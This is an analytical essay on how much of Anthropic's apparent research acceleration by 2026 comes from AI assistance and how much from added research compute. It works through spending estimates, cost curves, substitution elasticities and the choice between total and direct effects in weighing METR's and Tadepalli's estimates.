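Suppose Lab A and Lab B each went from 1,000 chips for experiments to 3,000 in one year. The next year, Lab A goes to 9,000 and Lab B to 18,000. Lab A has added three times as many chips as it did the year before, but its compute has tripled in both years, so the growth in compute is no reason to expect its research to speed up. Lab B has twice as many chips as its old trend would have given it. In Greenblatt's formula, that makes its software progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast as it would have been on that trend.

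If software progress doubled, Tadepalli's percentages imply that Anthropic's research compute should have been about 1.7 times its old trend by autumn 2026. He attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI and the compute it induced together, and 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. In his model, labor and research compute grow by the same factor and their exponents add up to 1, so each must be above its trend by that full factor. A lab that used to triple its research compute every year would have had to increase it about fivefold. The increase would have to be even larger if software progress more than doubled, which Cotra thinks was necessary for the finished models to improve twice as fast.

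### Total spending on compute

Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces the company's bill from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If spending had quadrupled every year, total compute would show no acceleration, and Tadepalli's argument would need Anthropic to have shifted chips from other uses to experiments. The growth was less regular than the average suggests:

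| Period | Compute spending | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | – |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | 5.8x |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion | 2.7x |
| January–September 2026 | $18.8 billion | 4.3x |

The amounts for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for an error of about 20% in either direction. The 2026 amount, and the $4.4 billion for the same months of 2025, come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Sacra counts "compute and infrastructure", which may be slightly broader than the cloud bills in the press reports.

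The 2.7 figure is the most useful comparison for METR's estimate because it describes growth from about mid-2024 to mid-2025, which is within METR's baseline period. The 5.8 figure mostly describes growth before that period. Anthropic's total spending accelerated in 2026 relative to 2.7, but hardly at all relative to You's long-run average of four.

Spending also grew faster than the number of chips, because about $5 billion of the bill for the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term compute at a higher price. If Anthropic paid double the usual price for it (an invented figure), the same compute would normally have cost $2.5 billion less, and spending over the nine months would have risen 3.7-fold instead of 4.3-fold, which is still more than 2.7-fold.

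Estimates of how many chips Anthropic had suggest an earlier jump in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and over a million a year later, roughly a fivefold increase. Spending rose only 2.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, perhaps because many of the chips arrived late in 2025 and Anthropic paid only a few months' rent on them that year. Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which may be cheaper. The fivefold figure is rough because Epoch AI derived the 2024 number from Anthropic's spending but the 2025 number mainly from an OpenAI memo to investors that estimated Anthropic's electrical capacity.

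Much of the new capacity was in Project Rainier, a group of data centers that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. By the end of 2025, its Indiana campus alone had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. If Anthropic used a large share of these chips for experiments, its research compute may have jumped around the time METR's faster pace begins.

That would support Tadepalli's claim that compute explains much of the acceleration, but it fits his mechanism poorly. Amazon must have started work on a campus of that size well before the chips were running. METR thinks causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. So when Amazon and Anthropic planned the campus, AI tools had probably not made researchers so productive that their need for experiments was the main reason to build it. If Anthropic ordered the compute for other reasons, it should be counted among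 the other causes of the acceleration, not as compute that AI induced.

### The share that went to research

Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* lists $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending under research and training and $2.7 billion under serving customers, so research and training made up 60% of the two combined. Epoch AI calls this category R&D compute, but Tadepalli uses the term more narrowly, because Epoch AI's category includes final training runs as well as experiments. The $4.1 billion comes from a press report of what Anthropic spent on training its models. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion from revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost 60% of revenue.

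A similar calculation gives a range for spending on research and training in the third quarter of 2026. According to Sacra, revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure, which puts revenue at about $17 billion. At 60 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have cost more than $10 billion, more than the entire compute bill, so serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue. The table shows what would have been left for research and training at three assumed lower serving costs.

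| Assumed cost of serving, per dollar of revenue | Left for research and training | Share of compute spending | Compared with an average quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $3.1 billion | 31% | 3.0x |
| 30 cents | $4.8 billion | 48% | 4.7x |
| 20 cents | $6.5 billion | 66% | 6.3x |

The middle of that quarter came about thirteen and a half months after the middle of 2025. In that time, spending on research and training would have grown 3.1-fold at the slower trend of 2.7 times a year, or 4.8-fold at You's average of four times a year. At a serving cost of 40 cents, spending did not outpace either trend. At 20 cents, it reached about twice the level implied by the slower trend, which is enough for Tadepalli's model if experiments grew in step with the whole category. But it reached only 1.3 times the level implied by the faster trend, which is too little for the model.

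Research and training took a larger share than in 2025 only if serving cost less than about 23 cents per dollar of revenue, a steep fall from 60 cents in little more than a year. This is possible, since Anthropic may have raised prices relative to its costs or learned to serve more customers with each chip. But the spending figures don't show a shift toward research, and over much of the plausible range of serving costs they imply a shift toward serving customers.

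Tadepalli's argument doesn't strictly need such a shift. Total spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 5.8 times the 2025 quarterly average, so even if research's share had stayed constant, research spending would have been well above the slower trend. The expensive short-term compute accounts for part of the difference, however. If research and training compute together did grow unusually fast, METR's finding about training compute would support his argument, since the additional chips would probably have gone to experiments or to employees' own use of Claude.

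Anthropic could settle much of this by regularly publishing how it divides its chips. In September 2026 it published a snapshot of its compute allocation along with its two other measures of AI development, but the test requires comparable figures from before and after October 2025. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such measures from inside the company. Their records might eventually show how the allocation changes, but they would start too late to cover autumn 2025, so Anthropic would also have to open its older records.

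In an interview given when Claude Opus 4.7 was Anthropic's newest model, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, finance chief Krishna Rao divided the company's uses of compute into developing models, speeding up employees' work and serving customers. When the interviewer suggested that one might naively expect each to get a third, Rao replied that each team explains what it would do with more compute, and they discuss which use would bring the best return. Anthropic can change the division fairly quickly because it can run all three kinds of work on any of its chips.

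This is close to how the lab behaves in Tadepalli's model. If AI made experiments more valuable, research teams would have a better case in these meetings, and Anthropic could give them more chips without waiting for new ones. But sales were growing fast, so the teams that serve customers would have a stronger case too. Rao's account is good evidence that Anthropic responds to incentives, but it doesn't show which incentive was stronger.

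Rao also said Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. A company most needs such a rule when customer demand might otherwise take chips away from research. His statement would be true of a lab that had cut research compute to the minimum as well as one that was expanding it quickly.

Even a precise count of research chips could understate the growth in experiments. Rao said each recent version of Claude had processed text more efficiently than the one before, so reinforcement learning also took less compute. If a trial that used to need 100 chips for a day now needs 50, the same chips can run twice as many trials. Researchers would learn more from their experiments without the extra spending expected under Tadepalli's argument.

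### Chips that do researchers' work

The compute that employees use to run Claude is hard to classify. Tadepalli's formula has one term for labor, including the work of AI systems, and another for research compute. An AI system that does research runs on chips, so its chip time could count under either term.

In a simple case, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) spends an hour reading earlier results and writing code. It then starts a three-hour run that trains a small model with the new code. The agent's hour naturally counts as labor because it replaces work a person would have done. The three-hour run counts as research compute because it tests an idea, as it would if a person had started it.

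Counting the compute used for AI labor as research compute can make research compute seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Imagine a lab that uses 1,000 chips for experiments and 100 to run AI agents for its staff. A year later it uses 3,000 for experiments, triple the year before, as usual, and 2,000 for agents. The total has grown about 4.5-fold, from 1,100 to 5,000, but all of the growth beyond the usual tripling came from AI labor.

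Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic probably have this problem. The $4.1 billion for research and training and the $2.7 billion for serving customers add up to the $6.8 billion that the press reported for 2025. Since the $2.7 billion is the cost of earning revenue, employees' own use of Claude is presumably part of the $4.1 billion. That use may be considerable, since Rao said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling that compute to customers if employees stopped using the models. Agents have taken on more of the research since then, so the compute they use has probably grown faster than the compute for experiments, and figures that combine the two would exaggerate the growth in compute for experiments.

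One could also make the opposite mistake and understate research compute. When an agent designs a set of experiments, runs them and reports the results, one might credit all of the work to AI and overlook the chips that ran the experiments, although the agent could have learned little without them. This would give AI more credit than Tadepalli's model allows.

Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it consists largely of running a model. Rao called it "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function". Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and the reward function scores those answers. The chips do much the same work, for different purposes, when Claude fixes a bug for a researcher and when a new version of Claude practices fixing bugs in a test of a new training method. If Anthropic later used a record of the first job as training data, the same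 chip time would have both advanced the research and helped make the next model.

A lab could handle most of these cases by recording the purpose of each job when it runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log of the chip-hours each job used, with separate labels for R&D, the company's internal use of its models, service to customers, and monitoring. The log is meant to let auditors verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show whether compute for experiments had grown faster than compute for agents. To test Tadepalli's claim, the R&D label would also have to separate experiments from final training runs. Someone would also have to decide in advance how to label jobs that serve two purposes, because changing the definitions halfway through could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

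### More compute at Google DeepMind

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more compute and organizational investment. DeepMind said at the time that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

This shows that a lab can beat its trend by adding resources while AI does much of the coding, and that a large share of AI-written code doesn't by itself reveal how much AI has sped up the research. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because DeepMind's explanation didn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training the finished model. If most of the increase went to training, Gemini 4 Argon is an example of the cause that METR ruled out at Anthropic. DeepMind's view may also have changed. In late November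 Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two labs also get their chips differently. Google allocates compute to DeepMind, which it owns, while Anthropic rents most of its chips from cloud companies. Google could give DeepMind more chips for many reasons besides its researchers becoming more productive. Epoch AI also warns that DeepMind's compute is hard even to define, because some of the lab's work may support Google's other businesses.

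Anthropic could also have expanded its research compute for reasons unrelated to its researchers' productivity. According to Sacra, its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. With that improvement in its finances, Anthropic could afford more experiments whether or not AI had made each one more worthwhile. Even clear evidence that research compute grew faster would therefore not show how much of the growth AI caused.

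## What if extra compute was costly, slow to arrive or less important?

If extra compute was expensive or slow to arrive, Anthropic would have added less of it than Tadepalli's central case assumes, and AI's share of the acceleration would be higher than 44%. A fairly small rise in cost is enough to raise AI's share above half, but a share near METR's 80% is much harder to reach. Greenblatt's exponents may also be wrong, which could move the share in either direction.

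Tadepalli anticipated most of these objections, and Barlark's summary gives his replies. In several of them, he works out what it would take for AI's share to reach 80%, but he seems to mean 80% of the gain that AI and research compute produced together, because Greenblatt's formula gives his figures only on that reading. METR's guess is a share of the whole acceleration, including other causes. Tadepalli's 44% is also a share of the whole, which leaves 36% for research compute and 20% for other causes.

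Tadepalli's central result is that AI accounts for 55% of this joint gain. If other causes account for a fifth of the whole acceleration, the joint gain is the other four-fifths, so an AI share of 80% in his replies is 64% of the whole. On that assumption, faster researchers alone could explain 80% of the whole only if Anthropic had added no research compute in response to AI.

### Rising cost

The central case assumes a constant price for research compute. In practice, a lab would start with the chips it can most easily spare, such as those idle when few customers are online. After that, it would have to rent more, delay a training run or turn customers away.

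A simple way to model this is to let the marginal cost of research compute rise in proportion to compute^h. If h is 0, the cost is constant, and if h is 1, it doubles whenever compute doubles. A labor uplift of K still makes one more unit of compute K^0.55 times as valuable at first, and the lab buys more until value and cost are equal. By then its compute has grown by a factor of

K^a, where a = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + h)

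With a constant cost, a is 1 and compute grows K-fold. With a rising cost, a is smaller. On a logarithmic scale, labor then contributes 0.55 to the joint gain for every 0.45a from compute, so AI's share of the joint gain is

0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45a)

K doesn't appear in this second formula, so the split is still the same for any labor uplift. The table uses a fourfold uplift only to show how much compute the lab would add.

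| Rise in marginal cost per doubling of research compute | Research compute when researchers are 4x as productive | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0x | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15x | 2.8x | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 2.0x | 72% | 57% |
| 2x | 1.6x | 77.5% | 62% |
| 2.5x | 1.5x | 81% | 64% |
| 4x | 1.3x | 85% | 68% |

According to Barlark, Tadepalli replies that AI reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold each time compute doubles. The exact figure from the formula is 2.4. At that rate, quadrupling the compute for experiments would make the last chip about six times as expensive as the first, which is hard to believe for a company that can rent chips from several suppliers.

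This argument works well against METR's 80% figure, but it is poor support for Tadepalli's own claim of "less than half". AI accounts for more than half of the total acceleration if the marginal cost rises by more than 15% per doubling. His claim therefore requires the cost to be almost constant, which he himself thinks is probably false.

### What extra compute cost in 2026

Anthropic paid more for some of its compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year, and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Anthropic had just agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, possibly at a large premium. Direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips, also rose in price, according to *Artificial Intelligence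 and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026).

We can't infer h from these figures, because prices can rise for everyone without any one lab's purchases pushing them up. But a general price rise also reduces how much compute a lab wants to add. In Greenblatt's formula, a 30% price rise cuts the best amount of research compute by 38% if the value of progress hasn't changed. The cut is this large because each extra chip is worth only slightly less than the one before, so a lab has to give up many chips before the last one is worth 30% more. A lab with a fourfold labor uplift would then have 2.5 times its old compute instead of four times, and AI's share of the acceleration would be 52%. With a twofold uplift, AI's share would be 64%.

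But the value of progress probably did change. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). If better models had become 30% more valuable to the company, that would have canceled the effect of the higher price.

Anthropic's short-term contracts allow a rough estimate of how steeply its costs rose as it bought more compute. These contracts made up about half of its compute bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Suppose Anthropic paid 50% more than usual for this compute (a made-up premium, but the same calculation works for any figure). The $5 billion would then have bought what normally costs $3.3 billion. Anthropic would have expanded its total compute by two-thirds beyond its long-term contracts, while the price of the last unit rose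 by half.

On a smooth curve through those two points, expanding total compute by one-third raises the price by about 26%. If experiments used a third of Anthropic's chips, doubling them would require an expansion of that size. With a 26% price increase per doubling, AI accounts for 53% of the whole acceleration. If Anthropic paid double the usual price, AI would account for 59%.

Other evidence suggests that costs rise more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could outbid many smaller buyers before it ran into the limits of world production. That won't last if the two companies' compute keeps growing faster than the world's total. In an example from the same newsletter, their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, so their combined share doubles in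 two and a half years. Assuming a constant cost would therefore be less accurate for 2028 than for 2026.

Borrowing doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a single Anthropic expansion, including $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and the largest part of this guaranteed debt had an interest rate of 5.75%. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without the guarantee, at 8.5%. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, the higher rate adds only about 8% to each payment. So even if suppliers had refused to guarantee any more of Anthropic's debt, higher interest rates alone would not have made its compute much more expensive.

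The cost of taking chips from customers is the hardest to estimate, and outsiders have no figures for it. When Anthropic moves a chip from serving to experiments, it loses the profit the chip would have earned. The first chips it moves might have served free users, and later ones might have served companies with large contracts, so this cost could rise quickly.

### How quickly Anthropic could adjust

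Even at a constant price, Anthropic might not have increased its research compute fast enough. The same formula covers this case if a measures how much of the full adjustment the lab has made. AI's share of the joint gain is 80% when a is 0.31. At that value, a fourfold labor uplift would leave the lab with only 1.5 times its old research compute, when the best amount was four times. Each further dollar of compute would have bought about $1.70 worth of progress.

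Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic would have left such an opportunity unused. Barlark would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't obsess over compute allocation every month, and he finds it hard to believe that a lab could have made less than a third of the adjustment after a full year. Rao's account of how Anthropic divides its compute supports Barlark because, according to Sozai, the company can quickly move chips between uses, using software that took years to build.

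New chips take much longer to arrive. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, and by August 2026 the first of the Google systems were being installed. Epoch AI expected the lenders to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as equipment arrived. If Anthropic had noticed in the spring of 2026 that its researchers needed more experiments and placed a similar order, most of the chips would have come after METR finished its work in October. In the meantime it would have had to take chips from other uses or rent them at short notice. Both are expensive, so much of the problem of delay is also a problem of cost.

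"A full year" also overstates the time Anthropic had, because AI didn't make its researchers much more productive all at once in October 2025. Suppose productivity grew by the same percentage every month for a year, and research compute always matched the level productivity had reached a fixed number of months earlier. For AI to be credited with 80% of the joint gain, that delay would have to be more than eight months. But the growth may have come later in the year. METR thinks other causes mattered more than AI in late 2025, and at the time of Mythos Preview Anthropic still estimated that AI had sped up its overall R&D by well under a factor of two. If all of the productivity growth came in the last six months, a delay of a little over four months would be enough.

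A four-month delay would not be shocking, even at a company that reviews its allocation every month. Managers need time to notice that experiments have become more valuable, and they may have promised the chips to a training run or a large customer. But Anthropic expected its models to improve and could have set compute aside in advance. Tadepalli's "less than half" limits the delay to about three months if productivity grew over the whole year, or about seven weeks if it grew only in the last six months.

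### Whether labor can replace compute

Tadepalli has another reply to the objection about cost. Barlark reports that if labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays under 75% even when the marginal cost rises fourfold with every doubling. Greenblatt's formula gives 85% in that case.

A lab has more reason to add compute when compute and its other research inputs are complements. Suppose a team can tell good ideas from bad ones only by testing each on 100 chips. If AI doubles the number of ideas but the team gets no more chips, the extra ideas are worthless because the team can't test them, so the lab will pay a great deal for more chips. A team that can sort its ideas by reasoning, or learn as much from smaller trials, needs extra chips less and will stop buying them sooner when they become expensive.

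Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. In a Cobb-Douglas model it is exactly 1. Forethought's ρ of −0.2 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

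Tadepalli's claim is correct only if the complements are strong. With a fourfold labor uplift and a fourfold rise in cost per doubling, an elasticity of 0.5 gives AI 72% of the joint gain, which is under his limit. Forethought's milder value of 0.83 gives 82%, which is well over it. As shares of the whole acceleration, these are 58% and 66%, so AI accounts for more than half in both cases. The Anthropic employee's remark that compute is a remaining bottleneck gives some support to the idea of complements, but it doesn't show whether the elasticity is closer to 0.5 or 0.83.

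In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year. They compared how much research compute a lab had per employee with how expensive employees were relative to compute. Compute became far cheaper over those years, but wages didn't fall. If labs responded by shifting heavily toward compute, it is probably easy to substitute compute for employees.

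Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. But as the leading models grow, an experiment large enough to be informative about them needs more chips, so their second estimate counted experiments near the size of the largest training runs instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and labs spent more on them anyway. The second estimate was −0.10, which isn't possible in their model but is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements, so more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

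The two results have opposite implications for Tadepalli. If the marginal cost of compute rises by half with each doubling, AI accounts for 85% of the joint gain for a fourfold labor uplift with an elasticity of 2.58, compared with 72% under Cobb-Douglas. With an elasticity of zero, AI would account for at most 55%.

Neither estimate is solid, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. The number of large experiments a lab could run therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate reflects only how headcount moved with prices. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account changed its result completely,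 which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* concludes from this work that compute for experiments could become a bottleneck if it strongly complements the capabilities of the models doing the research. Greenblatt's formula uses an elasticity of 1, which is a reasonable compromise between such different estimates but has little direct evidence behind it.

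### Other exponents

Greenblatt's guess that labor has an exponent of 0.55 matters as much as any assumption about cost. In his essay for Redwood Research, he calls exponents of 0.7 for labor and 0.3 for compute "somewhat plausible", along with the reverse, and says that the choice makes a big difference. Cotra assumes that labor and compute are about equally important, which amounts to an exponent of 0.5 for each. The table shows AI's share of the whole acceleration for these values, again with other causes at 20%.

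| Exponents for labor and compute | Constant marginal cost | Cost rises 1.5x per doubling | Cost rises 2x per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 24% | 45% | 52% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 44% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 56% | 65% | 68% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 72% | 75% | 76% |

Greenblatt considers it plausible that, at a constant cost, research compute accounts for anywhere from about a quarter to more than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli's result is near the middle of that range.

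One way to choose among these values is to look at how research organizations divide their spending. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a lab that buys the best mix of inputs spends on each in proportion to its exponent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method for research in general, and sets labor's exponent at 0.7 because about 70% of US R&D spending goes to labor. That is probably too high for AI labs, which spend a much larger share of their money on equipment than a typical research organization does.

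Tadepalli applies the method to AI companies, using cost estimates from Epoch AI. According to Barlark, he concludes that labor's exponent is below 0.55, and that the 90–10 split that would rescue METR's figure is implausible. The estimates cover Anthropic and two Chinese developers:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 25% |
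| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 28% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | at most $2.9 billion | at most 41% |

Anthropic's $2.9 billion covers all its spending except compute, because Epoch AI could not separate out staff costs. If the exponents matched these shares and the cost of compute was constant, AI would account for 20% to 33% of the total acceleration, less than Tadepalli's 44%.

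One good reason not to put labor's share that low is that Epoch AI's figures for R&D compute include final training runs. If Anthropic's $4.1 billion were divided in the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used, one part research to three parts training, only about $1 billion would have gone to experiments. Labor's share could then be as high as 74%. That is an upper limit, because the $2.9 billion counted as labor covers everything that isn't compute, including sales staff and offices.

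Labor in Greenblatt's formula means how fast staff work. Spending on staff also buys extra people, which he considers much less useful than speed, so staff's share of spending understates the importance of speed. For example, if doubling the staff helped only as much as making everyone 1.5 times as fast, a staff share of 41% would correspond to an exponent of 0.55, which is Greenblatt's guess. The same correction turns the upper limit of 74% into an exponent of 0.83.

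Shortages can distort cost shares too. A lab that can't find enough top researchers will spend less on labor than its importance justifies, and the same is true of compute when a lab can't get enough chips. Also, by 2026 the chips that ran Claude for Anthropic's researchers counted as compute in the accounts but as labor in the formula.

The cost shares are therefore better evidence against a 90–10 split than for any particular alternative. Even the most generous assumptions about labor don't produce an exponent of 0.9, but they can easily produce 0.7. With an exponent of 0.7, AI would account for more than half of the acceleration even if Anthropic could have bought as much compute as it wanted at a constant price.

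## Who gets credit for compute added because of AI?

METR and Tadepalli could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still attribute different shares of its research acceleration to AI, because "due to AI" has several meanings. Suppose Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had given them more ideas to test. One might credit AI with all the extra progress, since without AI the chips would have gone elsewhere, or credit the chips with part of it, since the researchers could not have tested so many ideas without the extra chips.

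### Total and direct effects

The total effect of AI is the pace of research with AI compared with the pace without it. Without AI, the lab would also lack its induced compute, which is the research compute it added because AI had made its researchers more productive. The direct effect is what AI adds while research compute stays fixed. In both definitions, "AI" means AI's help with the research. The comparison is not with a lab that has no AI at all, which would have nothing to sell and little money for chips.

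In the earlier example, a lab's researchers become four times as productive, so the lab quadruples its research compute, and its pace rises from 1 to 4. Without AI, the researchers would have worked at their old speed and the lab would have had no reason to add the chips, so the pace would have stayed at 1. The total effect of AI is therefore the whole gain of 3, which means that on Tadepalli's own account, AI gets 100% of the credit for what AI and research compute achieved together.

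The direct effect depends on how much compute one assumes the lab has:

| Research compute, compared with before | Pace without AI | Pace with AI | Gain from AI | AI's share of the joint gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.00 | 2.14 | 1.14 | 38% |
| 4x | 1.87 | 4.00 | 2.13 | 71% |

Adding the inputs one at a time gives the same shares. Holding compute at its old level is equivalent to adding AI first, and holding it at its new level is equivalent to adding AI last.

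If other causes supplied a fifth of the whole acceleration, as METR's guess implies, AI's share at this lab would be 80% as a total effect, compared with 30% or 57% as a direct effect. Tadepalli's figure of 44% falls between those two. All four percentages are consistent with the same facts about chips and experiments.

### Why the order of counting matters

AI multiplies the pace by 2.14 in both rows of the table, but it adds more when the chips have already made research faster. It adds 1.14 to a pace of 1 and 2.13 to a pace of 1.87.

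A square field shows where the difference comes from. A farmer extends a field from 100 by 100 meters (one hectare) to 214 meters long and 187 meters wide (four hectares). Lengthening alone would have added 1.14 hectares, and widening alone would have added 0.87. Together these make about two hectares, but the field grew by three. The remaining hectare is the new corner, which exists only because the farmer did both.

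In the lab, the corner is the progress that comes from testing additional ideas on additional chips. Whichever input is counted last gets credit for the whole corner. Averaging the two orders gives each input half, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This rule is fair in that it treats both inputs alike, but it doesn't show which of them was responsible.

The corner, the part of the joint gain that neither input could have produced alone, grows with the size of the change. It makes up 17% of the gain if researchers become twice as productive, 33% if they become four times as productive, and about half if they become ten times as productive. With a tenfold uplift, AI would get 28% of the gain if counted first and 80% if counted last. Tadepalli's constant 55% doesn't show how large the corner is.

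Another way to assign credit is to estimate how much of the gain the lab would lose today without each input. If it lost its AI tools but kept all its chips, its pace would fall from 4 to 1.87, a loss of 71% of the gain. If it kept the tools but gave up the added chips, its pace would fall to 2.14, a loss of 62%. By this measure, most of the speed-up depends on AI, and most of it also depends on compute.

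EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed, and disagreements of this kind may partly explain why. An employee who imagines losing Claude tomorrow will give AI a larger share than one who imagines having had Claude all year with last year's chips. Staff could also disagree about how useful Claude is.

### What METR may have meant

Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR credited induced compute to AI because, in Barlark's summary, that compute only mattered once AI had arrived. METR's 80% would then be AI's total effect, and Tadepalli would be splitting it into the part from faster researchers and the part from the chips Anthropic gave them.

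The stated reason, that the additional chips would have been useless without AI, is too strong for Greenblatt's formula, in which quadrupling compute would have raised the pace to 1.87 without any help from AI. The chips would have been useless only if labor and compute were perfect complements, so that researchers working at their old speed could not have used more chips. A better reason for crediting AI is that the lab would not have added the chips without it. This reason holds however useful the chips would have been without AI.

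METR's wording, as other writers report it, fits both definitions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR contrasts AI with "non-AI factors", which could include chips even if they were added because of AI. EconoTimes paraphrases the contrast as one between AI and factors unrelated to AI, which would leave induced compute on AI's side. Lorica attributes the 80% to "AI assistance", which sounds more like a direct effect. None of these phrases is reliable evidence for either definition, since METR may not have had the distinction in mind.

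METR's handling of training compute is a slightly better clue. METR treated faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation to AI and ruled it out. If it thought of research compute the same way, it would have counted additional experiments as a rival explanation, even if AI had prompted them, and its 80% would be closer to a direct effect. But training compute had not grown faster than usual, so METR never had to decide whether to credit AI for an increase that AI had caused.

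The evidence METR saw included "AI speedup analyses", according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes. If these used the definition in the Redwood Research essay, in which the speed of the staff's work varies but their number of chips stays fixed, they measured something close to a direct effect. METR could still have started from such an analysis and added its own judgment about what else AI had made possible.

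Cotra seems to have understood the finding as a direct effect. Cotra assumed that compute grew no faster than before, which rules out induced compute and makes the direct and total effects the same. This is a well-informed colleague's reading, but Cotra had not seen the report's redacted parts and could have been wrong about them.

The charitable reading is possible, but nothing in these accounts confirms it. METR could settle the question by stating whether it would have credited induced compute to AI, which would reveal nothing about Anthropic's chips. Barlark thinks an accounting choice this large is worth stating prominently, and that seems right, since the choice changes AI's share by up to 36 percentage points in Tadepalli's model.

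### Which definition to use

The total effect is the natural answer to the question "What did AI cause?" Suppose the sandwich shop's baker gets a tool for inventing recipes, and the owner rents a second oven because there are now twice as many trial loaves to bake. The tool's effect on the shop should include both the good recipes that came out of the second oven and the oven's rent. Likewise, anyone who credits AI with the progress from Anthropic's induced compute should subtract the cost of that compute before deciding how much AI was worth to the company.

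A drawback of total effects is that they don't divide the credit among causes. Anthropic needed a great deal of training compute to make the versions of Claude that now help its researchers. Without that training there would have been no AI help and no induced compute, so by the same reasoning the earlier training compute also caused 100% of the joint gain. If METR's 80% is read as a total effect, other causes could still have total effects of more than 20%.

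The direct effect instead measures what would happen if compute were held fixed. This matters for a question Tom Davidson (2026) asks in *Updates from METR report*, an article for Forethought: once AI does all of the research, is the feedback loop of AI improving itself strong enough to keep progress accelerating "even holding compute fixed"? Progress that depended on a lab buying more chips would be little evidence either way.

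For example, suppose AI doubles the productivity of the lab's researchers again, making them eight times as fast as they were originally. If the lab can also double its research compute again, its pace will rise from 4 to 8. If it can't add any compute, its pace will rise only to about 5.9. A forecaster who applies the total effect from a year of plentiful chips to a year of scarce ones will therefore expect much too large a gain. Using the direct effect instead will lead to too low a forecast for a lab that can buy all the chips it wants.

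Davidson's article also shows how easily people can overlook research compute. In the first version, posted to LessWrong on November 12, Davidson wrote that compute growth had not accelerated, "only labour". By November 18, Davidson had limited this statement to training compute and added that "non-AI inputs such as hiring or experiment compute" might have sped up. The new wording allows for the increase that Tadepalli proposed ten days later. Davidson also classifies experiment compute as a non-AI input, without considering whether it might have been added because of AI.

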